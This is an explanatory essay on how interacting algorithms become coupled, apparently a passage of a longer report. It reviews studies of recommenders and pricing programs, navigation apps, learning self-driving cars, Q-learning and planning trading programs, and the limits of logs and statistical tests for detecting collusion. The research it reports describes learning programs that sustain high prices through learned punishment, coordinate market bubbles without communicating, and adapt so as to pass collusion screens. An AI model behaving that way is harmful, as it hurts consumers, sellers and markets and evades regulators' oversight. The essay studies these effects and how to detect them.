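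Showing shoppers more products sometimes left them worse off. When the utility-maximising platform showed one, two or three products, average prices were 0.69, 0.91 and 1.31. Shopper utility rose from 0.552 to 0.651 with the second product but fell to 0.613 with the third. With all three shown, the platform could no longer leave out an expensive product, and some shoppers bought it because it suited them. When the products differed only in price, adding the third raised shopper utility from 0.618 to 0.636.

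In *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, from the Foster School of Business, Xu advises regulators who look only at the teams behind pricing algorithms: "Maybe you should also focus on the recommender system teams there." The advice is sensible because a platform that takes a commission has an obvious reason to favour revenue.

The size of the effect in real markets is much less certain. Three million rounds would take nearly six years even if prices changed every minute, although Xu and colleagues say that a shorter run mainly changes the size of the effects rather than their direction. Shoppers who already know what they want would also weaken the platform's influence. The simulated recommender calculates the best display from current prices and a model of shoppers that it already has, rather than learning from clicks, so only the sellers learn. The study therefore shows that a recommender can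 change what pricing programs learn, but not what happens when both learn at once.

### What a field test across platforms would need

Coupling can make systems behave less alike as well as more alike, so a search for matching behaviour would miss some of it. Two recommenders that serve increasingly different audiences may be as strongly coupled as two that converge on the same songs. The two may also be unconnected and run by companies that chose different markets.

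Almost no evidence outside simulation and theory distinguishes these possibilities. Ginart and colleagues used real data sets but simulated the users' choices between systems. Xu and colleagues took their shoppers' behaviour from a real experiment but simulated the platform and the sellers. Narang and colleagues tested their methods on an artificial example and on one that combined simulation with data from ride-hailing companies. The mechanisms are plausible, but their strength is unknown. Some require only that people use two platforms or choose between them.

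A field test would need two platforms, A and B, with many users in common. A would change its recommendations in randomly chosen regions, for example by showing fewer cooking videos. It would have to randomise regions rather than individual users because B probably trains one model on everybody in a region, so a change in some users' behaviour would also alter what B recommended to the comparison group. The regions would have to be separate enough for B to train a different model in each.

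B would also need to freeze its model in half of the regions where A made the change, and in half of those where it didn't. With a frozen model, any difference in what people watch on B comes from the audience. Where B keeps retraining, the difference also includes the effect of what its model has learned.

Suppose that, in the video-app equations, B is showing 25 minutes of cooking videos an evening and affects its own data as before, with a coefficient of 0.6. If 30% of B's viewers also use A, and A's change makes them watch 10% less cooking on B, average cooking viewing on B falls by 3%, or 0.75 minutes. If B's model is frozen, the drop stops there. If B keeps retraining, it shows fewer cooking videos, people watch fewer still, and the total drop eventually reaches 7.5%. A test that stopped before B retrained would miss 60% of that drop, and one that stopped after a single retraining would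 miss 36%.

The researchers would need logs from both companies showing both what each recommender showed and what people clicked. To confirm that the effect travelled through shared users, they would also need volunteers who let them link their activity on the two platforms. B's engineers shouldn't know which regions A had changed, because they might otherwise copy the change or respond to it themselves.

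Testing how recommenders interact with pricing programs would require a different kind of randomisation. A seller usually charges all shoppers the same price, so if a platform changed its recommendations for only half of them, the seller's program would respond to both groups combined. Xu and colleagues say that such field experiments need better methods for handling this interference. Randomising whole product categories would avoid much of it, provided few sellers set prices jointly across categories.

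## Whether it occurs in traffic and financial trading

Navigation apps affect each other through the roads their users share, and trading programs affect each other through the prices that their orders move.

### Two apps and two routes

Suppose 1,000 commuters choose each morning between two routes, and each route takes 10 + 0.02*n* minutes when *n* drivers use it. If the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. Now suppose two rival apps each guide 30% of the drivers, and both send all their users to whichever route was faster the day before. The other 400 drivers split evenly. One route then has 800 drivers and the other has 200, and these numbers swap the next day.

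| Apps that react to yesterday's times | Drivers on each route | App users' trip (minutes) | Other drivers' average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 and 500 | – | 20 | 20 |
| One | 650 and 350 | 23 | 20 | 20.9 |
| Two | 800 and 200 | 26 | 20 | 23.6 |

The first app adds 0.9 minutes to the average trip and the second adds another 2.7, because the extra delay grows with the square of the imbalance. App users are delayed most because they crowd whichever route their app recommends.

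The apps are coupled and move in unison, but no two companies would agree to this outcome. Either app could cut its users' average trip from 26 minutes to 20 by splitting them evenly, even if the other changed nothing.

A gentler rule can also fail when two apps use it. Suppose each app normally splits its users evenly, but moves 15 of them off a route for every minute it was slower than the other route the day before. One morning, 50 extra drivers happen to take route A, which makes it two minutes slower than route B. The table shows how many drivers above or below 500 use route A on the following days.

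| Day | One app | Two apps | Two apps that average the last two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| 1 | −30 | −60 | −30 |
| 2 | +18 | +72 | −12 |
| 3 | −11 | −86 | +25 |
| 4 | +6 | +104 | −8 |
| 5 | −4 | −124 | −10 |

The disturbance fades with one app but grows by 20% a day with two, and by day 10 the number of drivers on each route swings between 800 and 200. Neither company could find this problem by testing only its own app.

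Averaging helps because a crowded day on route A and a crowded day on route B partly cancel out. The averages for the two routes then differ less, so the apps redirect fewer drivers.

### Old information and unstable traffic

Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied the same problem with continuously flowing traffic. In their model, drivers choose between two identical roads that slow as they fill, and favour the one that seemed faster some time ago. Any imbalance fades if this information is only slightly old, but beyond a critical delay, the swings in traffic between the roads grow until both jam, even when they could easily have carried the traffic.

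The critical delay in this model is fairly long. The equations give about 5.5 times the time needed to drive the empty road when the roads carry about 85% of the traffic they could, and about 2.7 times at 95%. For a road that takes ten minutes when empty, those delays are 55 and 27 minutes. Krall and colleagues also count the time before a driver reaches the road in question, so the total delay may still exceed the critical one even if an app updates every few minutes. The drivers in the model also react mildly, with 27% still choosing a road that looks slower by a whole empty-road trip. Stronger reactions would shorten the critical delay.

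Averaging increased the traffic the roads could carry when the information was old, but reduced it when the information was nearly current, because including older measurements adds delay.

Krall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets. When the information was old, the grid carried more traffic if only some drivers received it and the rest chose at random. At the longest delay, even having every driver choose at random could work better than informing everyone. Informing every driver worked best when the information was nearly current.

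Instability can also arise when drivers change route during a trip. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model apps that update each driver's route at the next junction. Their network has a balanced state in which no driver could save time by switching, but with two parallel highways, traffic can keep swinging around that state without settling. They propose controlling how quickly travellers react, for example by adjusting how often the apps update their advice.

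The swings disappear under other assumptions. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, prove that traffic in their two-route model always settles. The split between the routes depends directly on current travel times, with no delay, which probably explains the difference.

Even so, traffic can settle into an inefficient pattern. Suppose 2,500 cars an hour approach a short road that can carry 1,000 and a long road that can carry 2,000. If the short road is still quicker when full, the apps may direct 1,300 cars an hour to it. A queue at its entrance then grows by 300 cars an hour, while the long road still has room. Toso and colleagues find that such queues are likely when many drivers use apps and follow them closely.

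In all three models, the rule for responding to traffic is fixed, so none of the systems learns. The models also don't distinguish between one large app and several apps that give similar advice. They support an explanation based on shared, outdated information. The travel times are a common cause of what the apps recommend, though an unusual one, because the apps' own users helped produce them.

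None of the three studies measured what happened on real roads as more drivers adopted apps. Bianchin and Pasqualetti combine their simulations with data from highway sensors, but only to illustrate the theory. Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effect in real street networks to future work.

Researchers could base a good field test on this model. In it, a full swing from one road to the other and back takes about twice the delay plus a constant when the delay is near its critical value. If an app used information that was ten minutes older on randomly chosen days, swings caused by delay should take about 20 minutes longer on those days, while swings caused by traffic lights or school hours should not change. Researchers could also check whether a rival app's recommendations started to follow the slower rhythm, which would be direct evidence of coupling.

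### Cars that learn which route to take

Learning from its users' trip times would push an app to stop sending them all to the same road. Researchers have tested this kind of learning with simulated self-driving cars that choose a route each day and adjust their choices based on how long the trip took.

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one where the routes meet. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if all the drivers take the shorter route and 65.9 seconds if they all take the longer one. In both cases, no driver gains by switching alone.

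When the researchers replaced one human driver with a learning car, it soon found the best route with every algorithm they tried. They then replaced ten drivers and tested seven algorithms over about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of daily trips. Only two, IPPO and MAPPO, settled on the best choice. The table shows average trip times in seconds when all the drivers had started on the shorter route.

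| Algorithm | Does each car train separately? | Learning cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 22 drivers human) | – | – | 53.1 |
| IPPO | Yes | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| IQL | Yes | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| ISAC | Yes | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| MAPPO | No | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| QMIX | No | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| VDN | No | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| MASAC | No | 69.3 | 70.1 |

With the five algorithms that didn't settle, human drivers' trips took 25% to 35% longer than the original average. When everybody had started on the longer route, however, human drivers had slightly shorter trips with those five algorithms than with the two that settled (about 61 seconds against 62.5), while the learning cars' trips lengthened from 70 seconds to between 78 and 84.

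Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars, an example of the moving target problem in a very simple setting. Human drivers who adapted made the problem worse. When Psarou and colleagues let them switch routes occasionally, IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but traffic moved away from the better outcome and human trips rose to 74 and 78 seconds.

In a follow-up, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) changed the cars' reward. With three algorithms and purely selfish cars, human trips averaged 64 to 70 seconds. When each car also lost reward for delaying others, human trips fell to between 51 and 52 seconds, and the learning cars' own trips became shorter too. MAPPO was among the algorithms that did badly with selfish cars, although it had settled in the first study, so the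 result seems to depend on details of the training.

The remedy would be hard to use on real roads. To find out how much a car delayed the others, the researchers reran the whole day without it. Ten cars with two routes each can choose routes in 1,024 combinations, and rerunning each combination once without each car takes 10,240 extra simulations. A company could do this only if it had a good simulator and knew what other vehicles were doing.

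Learning worked better in a larger experiment. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) used a program called PARCOUR to simulate 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 days, learning cars replaced 377 of the drivers. Each car trained its own neural network only on its own trips. For 3,000 days only the cars learned, and for the last 2,000 the human drivers adapted as well.

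| What the cars tried to do | Change in the cars' trip times | Change in human trip times | Change for all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten their own trips | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The selfish cars gained by filling the best routes, which pushed some human drivers onto worse ones. This doesn't show that the cars coordinated, because the simulated humans choose partly at random and a car could gain just by picking the fastest route more reliably. Each car also received separate counts of the humans and other learning cars that had already taken each route on the same trip, which competing companies wouldn't normally have.

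Cars rewarded for improving the average trip of all the vehicles around them made traffic worse. A likely reason is that one car's choice barely changes that average, so the reward gave each car very little information about its own decision. The follow-up by Psarou and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating each car's effect separately.

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a later simulation program, gives three smaller examples. On a road network from Ingolstadt, selfish learning cars replaced 20 of 100 human drivers, and IQL earned the highest rewards of the algorithms tested, although it had failed with two routes. On a Cologne network, 40 of 100 drivers were replaced by cars that tried to delay humans and succeeded. On a Manhattan network, learning cars had shorter trips than human drivers, but their advantage shrank as their share of traffic grew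 from 12.5% to 20%. Crowding would explain this, since each additional car that finds a good route makes that route slower.

These experiments give little support to learned punishment. When a car takes the fast road, the others don't respond by blocking it later. The two-route results fit the sceptics' view better, because the trouble comes mostly from slow or failed learning. A field test could freeze the routing policies of a real fleet on randomly chosen days. If the cars' continued learning disrupts traffic, human drivers should have shorter or steadier trips on those days, provided the frozen policies were good.

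### Speculators who hold back

In a stock market, traders who know something valuable face a problem much like that of two sellers. The more they buy, the more the price rises, and the less each of them earns per share. They would earn more in total if they all bought less.

Suppose a share normally costs $100, but speculators A and B have learned that it is worth $112. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

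| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

The first row is the competitive outcome and the second is what a cartel would choose. The third shows why a cartel is hard to maintain, since A gains $225 by buying more while B holds back. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because the price rises to only $106 when the share is worth $112.

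*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the two speculators in a market model with Q-learning programs. The market also contains noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who don't react to news about it. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but not the other program's orders.

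In all these experiments, the programs earned more than the competitive profit. Their profits were highest when noise trading was either very low or very high. Dou and colleagues attribute the two peaks to different causes.

### Punishment when the price is a clear signal

When there is little noise, an unexpected price usually means that someone has traded too aggressively, and the programs learned to monitor prices for this. With low noise and many investors who ignored news, the programs' collusion index averaged about 0.75, which meant profits roughly 10% above the competitive level.

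Dou and colleagues tested for punishment by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders that moved the price against the speculators. When the order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs didn't react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount for all three sizes, and then returned to normal over the following rounds. That pattern fits a rule that starts a short trading war whenever the price crosses a threshold.

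Neither program had acted aggressively in this test, but the programs retaliated after bad luck because they couldn't distinguish it from a rival's aggression. The same thing happened in Calzolari and colleagues' market with hidden quantities.

Another test provides even stronger evidence of a reward-and-punishment strategy. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the collusion index fell to zero. The programs could still learn from their profits, so a general tendency to make mistakes can't explain the high index in this market.

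### Shared caution when the price is noisy

When there was a lot of noise, the programs didn't react to unexpected prices, but they still traded cautiously. Dou and colleagues attribute this caution to a bias in how the programs learn.

Suppose that B buys 300 shares. A's average profit is then $2,000 if it buys 400 and $1,800 if it buys 300, and A's estimates start out correct. In a round when A has bought 400, noise traders push the price up by $20, and A loses $6,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight on later rounds, its estimate for 400 shares falls from $2,000 to $1,920. After two more such rounds it is about $1,762, so A switches to 300 shares.

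If the $20 had gone the other way, A's estimate for 400 shares would have been too high, but A would have kept buying 400 and later results would have corrected the error. After bad luck, A stops buying 400, so the estimate stays too low until A happens to try that order again. Bad luck can also lower the estimate for 300 shares, but the same price movement changes it by only $60 instead of $80. Over a long run, the programs therefore abandon large orders more often than small ones.

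Both programs have this bias, so both hold back and profit. If B alone had it, A would buy 450 and B would earn less than under competition. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

The second mechanism resembles the linked estimation errors in Banchio and Mantegazza's experiment. Those programs kept each other's estimates wrong by reacting to each other, but a program in the noisy market could become too cautious without any rival. The two programs make the same mistake because they have the same design and because noise traders move the price for both at once. Common origin explains this outcome at least as much as coupling does.

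All the speculators in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps to produce both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary. In an extension, they let the programs choose how slowly to update their estimates. Slower updating gives more accurate results, but the programs could settle on the less accurate versions, even when one of them could have gained by switching alone. This is some evidence that the bias could last, though every option was a form of Q-learning.

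Another weakness is training time, since the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per millisecond during ordinary trading hours, that would take between 5.6 hours and about eight and a half years. But in the model, the asset's true value becomes known at the end of every round, which seldom happens within a millisecond in a real market.

### Programs that plan ahead

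The speculators described so far trade a new asset in every round, so they can't push up an asset's price and sell it later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents further work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators can do this. Knowledge at Wharton covered this work for a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* in October 2026.

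The new market includes investors who buy when prices have been rising and sell when they have been falling. Speculators can exploit them by buying together, waiting for these followers to push the price above the asset's value, and then selling together. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low.

This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Suppose a share worth $110 has risen to $125, and two speculators both plan to sell on Friday. Each would do better to sell on Thursday, before the other's sales bring the price down. The threat of punishment is also weak, because speculators can do little to one that abandons the plan before a large bubble has formed.

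Dou reports that learning programs with an added planning component overcame both problems without communicating. They learned more complicated price triggers, and when the followers reacted strongly to past prices, the programs created bubbles and then sold in coordination. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a summary of both projects, contrasts this with ordinary Q-learning programs, which react to past results and didn't do the same. The work supports the reward-and-punishment explanation and suggests that more capable programs could coordinate in more damaging ways.

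Unplanned coordination can also make a market fragile. *Ex Machina* simulates investors in a mutual fund, where early withdrawals can hurt those who stay. In these simulations, the outcome depended on the type of program as well as the incentives. Q-learning investors coordinated but withdrew early too often, which made the fund more fragile. Investors run by large language models behaved more as economic theory predicts, but they held different beliefs about the outcome, which weakened their coordination.

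### What trading records would have to contain

Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that high-frequency trading programs already behave cooperatively without human input. The remark is a reason to investigate, but what looks like coordination could also be similar programs reacting to the same news.

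Goldstein argues that the simulations are credible guides to real markets because the programs, unlike human subjects, aren't influenced by the knowledge that they are in an experiment. That removes one problem with laboratory studies, but a bigger one is that the simulated market stays the same for billions of rounds, while real markets change as firms replace their programs and new competitors arrive. The same program may therefore learn different behavior in a real market.

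The two explanations predict opposite effects of noise trading on speculators' profits. If threats keep speculators from trading aggressively, their profits should fall as noise trading increases, and most of their extra profit should come from investors who ignore news. If shared caution is responsible, profits should rise with noise trading, and most of the extra profit should come from the noise traders. To tell which explanation is right, a regulator would need records that link each order to the program that placed it, and a way to identify the other kinds of trader.

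A more direct test would be for one firm to switch to a program that places larger orders whenever they are profitable. The firm would have to choose the date of the switch at random. Rivals that relied on punishment should respond with a burst of aggressive trading soon after the price moved further than expected. If the rivals were merely cautious, they should not, and the new program should keep its extra profit at least until they learned something new.

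## What ordinary logs cannot show

Petrol stations, online shops and trading firms keep logs that passively record their systems' inputs, actions and earnings. These logs can show that one seller's price tends to follow another's, but often can't show why, however long they are.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose two petrol stations each set one price a day. The log records p₁ and p₂, how many cents each price is above or below its usual level.

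In the hidden-cost world, the stations ignore each other. A wholesale cost *c*, which the log leaves out, varies from day to day with a variance of 1. Station 1 pays the new cost at once, and station 2 pays it a day later:

p₁(t) = c(t) + e(t)

p₂(t) = c(t − 1) + u(t)

Here *e* and *u* are random noise, each with a variance of 1. In the follower world there is no hidden cost. Station 1's price is random noise with a variance of 2, and station 2 copies half of station 1's deviation from the day before:

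p₂(t) = 0.5p₁(t − 1) + v(t)

The noise *v* has variance 1.5. The cost and all the noise terms are independent of each other and across days.

| | Hidden-cost world | Follower world |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of p₁ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Variance of p₂ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5² × 2 + 1.5 = 2 |
| Covariance of p₂ with the previous day's p₁ | variance of *c* = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| All other covariances | 0 | 0 |
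| Change in p₂ if someone forces p₁ up by 2 cents | 0 | 1 cent, a day later |

If the cost and the noise follow normal distributions, the variances and covariances determine everything else about the data, so both worlds produce logs with the same distribution. When station 1 charges 2 cents more than usual in either world, station 2 charges 1 cent more than usual the next day, on average. In the hidden-cost world, about half of station 1's extra 2 cents comes from a higher cost, which then reaches station 2. The stations are coupled only in the follower world, but which world produced the prices cannot be determined from the prices themselves.

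### What lead-lag tests measure

Researchers often look for influence with a lead-lag test, most commonly Granger causality, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, warns that the name is misleading because the test detects prediction, not cause. In both worlds, knowing station 1's Monday price reduces the error variance in predicting station 2's Tuesday price from 2 to 1.5. The test therefore gives the same result in both, and anyone who reads it as proof of influence will be wrong in the hidden-cost world.

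A hidden cause can also make a nonexistent influence look stronger than a real one. *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* (Geiger, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a hidden series affects two recorded ones. The first recorded series has an effect of 0.1 on the second, and the second has no effect on the first. A regression on the recorded series alone gives 0.08 for the real effect and 0.35 for the nonexistent one.

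An accurate record of the cost would solve the problem in the hidden-cost world, because station 1's price would then add nothing to the prediction of station 2's price. Suppose instead that the log contains a cost index that equals *c* plus an error with a variance of 1. The best prediction of station 2's price then gives a weight of 1/3 to the index and 1/3 to station 1's price. The index lowers the weight on station 1's price from 1/2, but the correct weight is zero. Even with an error variance of only 0.1, that weight is 1/12, which would be statistically significant in a long enough log. A study that controls for costs with a regional average could therefore find coupling where there is none.

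Some hidden variables are less misleading. Suppose station 1 influences a third station, which influences station 2, and the log omits the third. A lead-lag test would wrongly suggest that station 1 affects station 2 directly, but it would correctly indicate that changing station 1's price changes station 2's.

The two worlds would also be easier to tell apart if the noise weren't normally distributed. Suppose that station 1's price occasionally jumps by 10 cents. In the follower world, station 2's price always rises by about 5 cents the next day. In the hidden-cost world, it rises by about 10 cents if the cost caused the jump and doesn't change if noise did. If both causes are equally common, the average rise is the same in both worlds, but the pattern is different. Geiger and colleagues prove that non-normal noise can reveal the true influences in a broad class of linear models, provided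 that the hidden series don't outnumber the recorded ones. This approach depends on the linear model being right.

### Coarse and incomplete records

A log can hide coupling as well as falsely suggest it. If the follower world's log recorded prices only every other day, it would not show station 2's response, because each recorded price would affect only an unrecorded one. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) notes that coarse records can also have the same effect as a hidden common cause, even when they include every relevant variable. Some of the German petrol stations changed their prices nine times a day, so a daily log would not show which station changed its price first.

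Logs also don't show what a program would have done in situations that never came up. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a price record as following one path through a learned policy. In the standard market, a program has a response to each of 225 situations, but once both programs have settled at 1.78, the log contains only one of those situations, repeated. A program that would answer a price cut with a price war leaves the same record as one that would ignore the cut. The log from the training period covers more situations, but the program's responses were still changing then.

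Some tests draw stronger conclusions by assuming more about the market. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) assumes that a regulator knows two sellers' prices and the shocks to demand. The method finds the demand curves under which the prices come closest to being best replies to each other. It then checks whether the remaining gaps fit the kind of distribution that slightly imperfect competitors would produce. The regulator must know the general form of that distribution in advance. The model also assumes that sellers have no costs, so a hidden wholesale cost could make competing sellers fail the test.

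### Bidders that look competitive one at a time

Many tests for algorithmic collusion check one seller's record for prices that are too high. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such tests can be useless for detecting some harmful behaviour.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Suppose that public information explains part of each bid and the rest looks random to an outsider. Suppose also that two bidders' random parts become correlated, but each bidder's own bids keep the same distribution as under competition. A test that uses only one bidder's history will then raise an alarm exactly as often as it would under competition. If its false-positive rate is 5%, its power, or chance of detecting the pair, is also 5%, however much data it uses.

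The seller loses money when bidders coordinate. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the winner pays its bid. If they bid independently, the top bid is below *x* only when both bids are, which has probability x², so the top bid averages 2/3. If their bids always match, the top bid averages 1/2. The seller's revenue falls by a quarter, although each bidder's bids average 1/2 in both cases.

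Taking turns to bid high would help the seller rather than the bidders. If one bidder always bids 1 minus the other's bid, the top bid averages 3/4, which is higher than with independent bidding.

Bidders don't automatically gain what the seller loses, because a pair with correlated bids wins less often against outsiders. Correlated bidders still gained in every case Xu and colleagues checked where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably. But against an outsider that always bid 0.9, two bidders who each valued the item at 1 earned less when their bids moved together (0.005 per round instead of 0.009).

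The result also depends on the shared influence being new in every round. If it lasts from one round to the next, each bidder's own record contains runs of high and low bids, which a single-bidder test can detect.

The result doesn't apply to anyone who can compare the bidders. A seller could pair each of A's bids with one of B's from a different round and average the higher bid in each pair. In the uniform example, this average would be 2/3 for the shuffled bids and 1/2 for the real ones, which would expose the correlation. When Xu and colleagues simulated eight bidders, two of them correlated, tests that compared pairs reached 100% power. Tests of single bidders still flagged correlation at only about their false-positive rate after 20,000 rounds. If honest bidders are independent, a pairwise test has an even chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 after 200 rounds, or 0.022 after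 20,000.

### Correlated bids from language models

Xu and colleagues tested whether such correlations arise without any plan by having 20 language models from 19 developers bid on the same series of simulated orders. They ran each model with three prompts, for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). They then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain and measured the correlation of what was left.

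The table shows the average correlations at a temperature of 0.3.

| What the researchers removed | Two copies of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear effects of two order features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| Linear effects of all six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| Curved and combined effects of all six | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

The correlation between different models disappears when the analysis includes all six features, so it came from a common cause, the orders themselves. An auditor whose log contained only two features would have found a small correlation between unrelated bidders and might have suspected them of coordinating.

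The correlation of +0.053 between copies of the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) fits the common-origin view, but it is small. For two normally distributed bids, it would lower the average top bid by about 1.5% of a standard deviation. It would also be undetectable in any one pair's log, because chance alone produces correlations of around 0.07 in 200 rounds.

The evidence for it is also uneven. In the strictest analysis, the interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, and the average for individual developers' models ranged from −0.05 to +0.17. The correlation did fall as temperature rose, as one would expect if extra randomness made copies of a model less alike.

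### How alike honest bidders already are

In a real market, a pairwise test has to distinguish suspicious pairs of bidders from honest ones, even though honest bidders may be far from independent. Xu and colleagues examined this using auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds transactions in blocks. Specialist firms called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have theirs added. The data cover 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days.

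The next table tracks 55 pairs of builders that shared at least 3,000 auctions. After allowing for public information, it shows the correlation that the top 5% of pairs exceeded and the correlation that chance alone would produce.

| Auctions per pair | Actual bids | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

To wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest pairs, a screen has to set its threshold above the 95th percentile of their correlations. More data makes the estimates more precise but hardly changes this minimum threshold, because the bidders remain just as similar. Some of the high correlations came from single companies that lawfully bid under several names. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could identify as such, the minimum threshold was still 0.81. It fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs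 that bid at nearly the same moment.

By one estimate, five bidders who kept their correlation at 0.50 could take about 4.6% of the sellers' revenue without standing out. The estimate combines two separate findings, because the builders don't run language models, and the copies of language models were far from a correlation of 0.50. No one knows whether the remaining pairs were all honest, and if some were colluding, the true floor is lower.

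Pairwise correlation was much better at finding bidders with a common owner. On one day with partial ownership records, a threshold of 0.80 caught 96% of the known same-owner pairs and flagged about 5% of the others. The accuracy is uncertain because there were only 24 known same-owner pairs, from six owners. Xu and colleagues argue that regulators should use public bids to count how many independent decision-makers a market has. Grouping 40 bidding names by known owner raised a standard concentration index from 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal competitors, to 0.228, equivalent to between four and five.

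### What bidding records can reveal

Bidding records can provide strong evidence that bidders are not competing if they include the losing bids. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) studied about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan, where the lowest bid usually wins, and found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one.

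Suppose a firm wins 20 of 100 auctions, bidding 100 million yen each time. If no rival comes within 1% of its winning bids, the firm could have bid 1% more, still won all 20, and received 20 million yen more for the same work. A firm that is competing should keep raising its bids at least until a further 1% increase would lose it about 1% of its wins. A firm with high costs should raise them further, because losing a contract also saves it the cost of the work.

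This reasoning holds regardless of the firms' costs or what they know about each other. A firm that sees the results of many auctions should learn roughly how often a given bid wins. But the test assumes that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of later ones.

The method avoids the difficulty with the two petrol stations because it checks whether each firm was bidding in its own immediate interest, not who influenced whom. Anyone with all the bids can do this, because the auction's rules determine who would have won if one firm had bid differently. A shop's log, by contrast, doesn't show how many customers would have bought at another price.

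Bids can also be suspicious when a small cut would have won far more work. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, a 2% cut would have raised a firm's chance of winning from about 23% to 66%. High costs could explain why firms didn't cut their bids, but would make it even harder to explain why winners didn't bid more.

Chassang and colleagues combined both checks to calculate the largest share of bids that could have been competitive. In Tsuchiura, that share was 87% when they considered only small increases, and 40% when they also considered cuts and assumed that firms bid at least 2.5% above their costs.

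Official investigations provide some confirmation. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three, the gap above the winning bid disappeared once the investigation began. In the fourth, the gap remained, but those firms at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

A related method uses only auctions that were nearly tied. A firm with lower costs will win more often, so a long run of wins is weak evidence of collusion. But when two competing firms bid almost the same amount, each should be about equally likely to have the lower bid. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) uses such auctions to separate cost advantages from arrangements in which firms take turns or let the current contractor win.

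Failing one of these tests doesn't prove collusion. Chassang and colleagues point out that a firm with mistaken beliefs about its rivals can also fail, and that the tests can't distinguish tacit from explicit agreements. This seriously limits their use on learning programs. A program that avoids price cuts because it expects punishment and an oblivious seller that misjudges its demand both pass up immediate profits, so both could fail. Such a test could show that something other than ordinary competition was keeping prices high, but not whether the cause was learned punishment or linked estimation errors.

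Firms may also learn to pass tests for collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention, firms' bids no longer failed a test for bid-rigging, but the firms seemed to be still colluding and actively hiding the evidence. Passing such a test after an investigation is therefore weak evidence that collusion has stopped. Screening may still hurt cartels, because avoiding detection may force them to give up some of their profit. Chassang and colleagues cite theoretical work of their own in which screens like theirs always leave a cartel worse off, even one that adapts to them.

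### Why a list of inputs isn't enough

A regulator could instead ask what information a pricing program receives. Harrington suggested in 2018 that regulators could prohibit programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices, in a market as simple as the one Calvano and colleagues studied. Without that input, a program can't reward or punish its rival.

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, studied two Q-learning programs that each saw only their own last price. The market was like the standard one, but with five possible prices and products that were closer substitutes. Over 100 simulations, average prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

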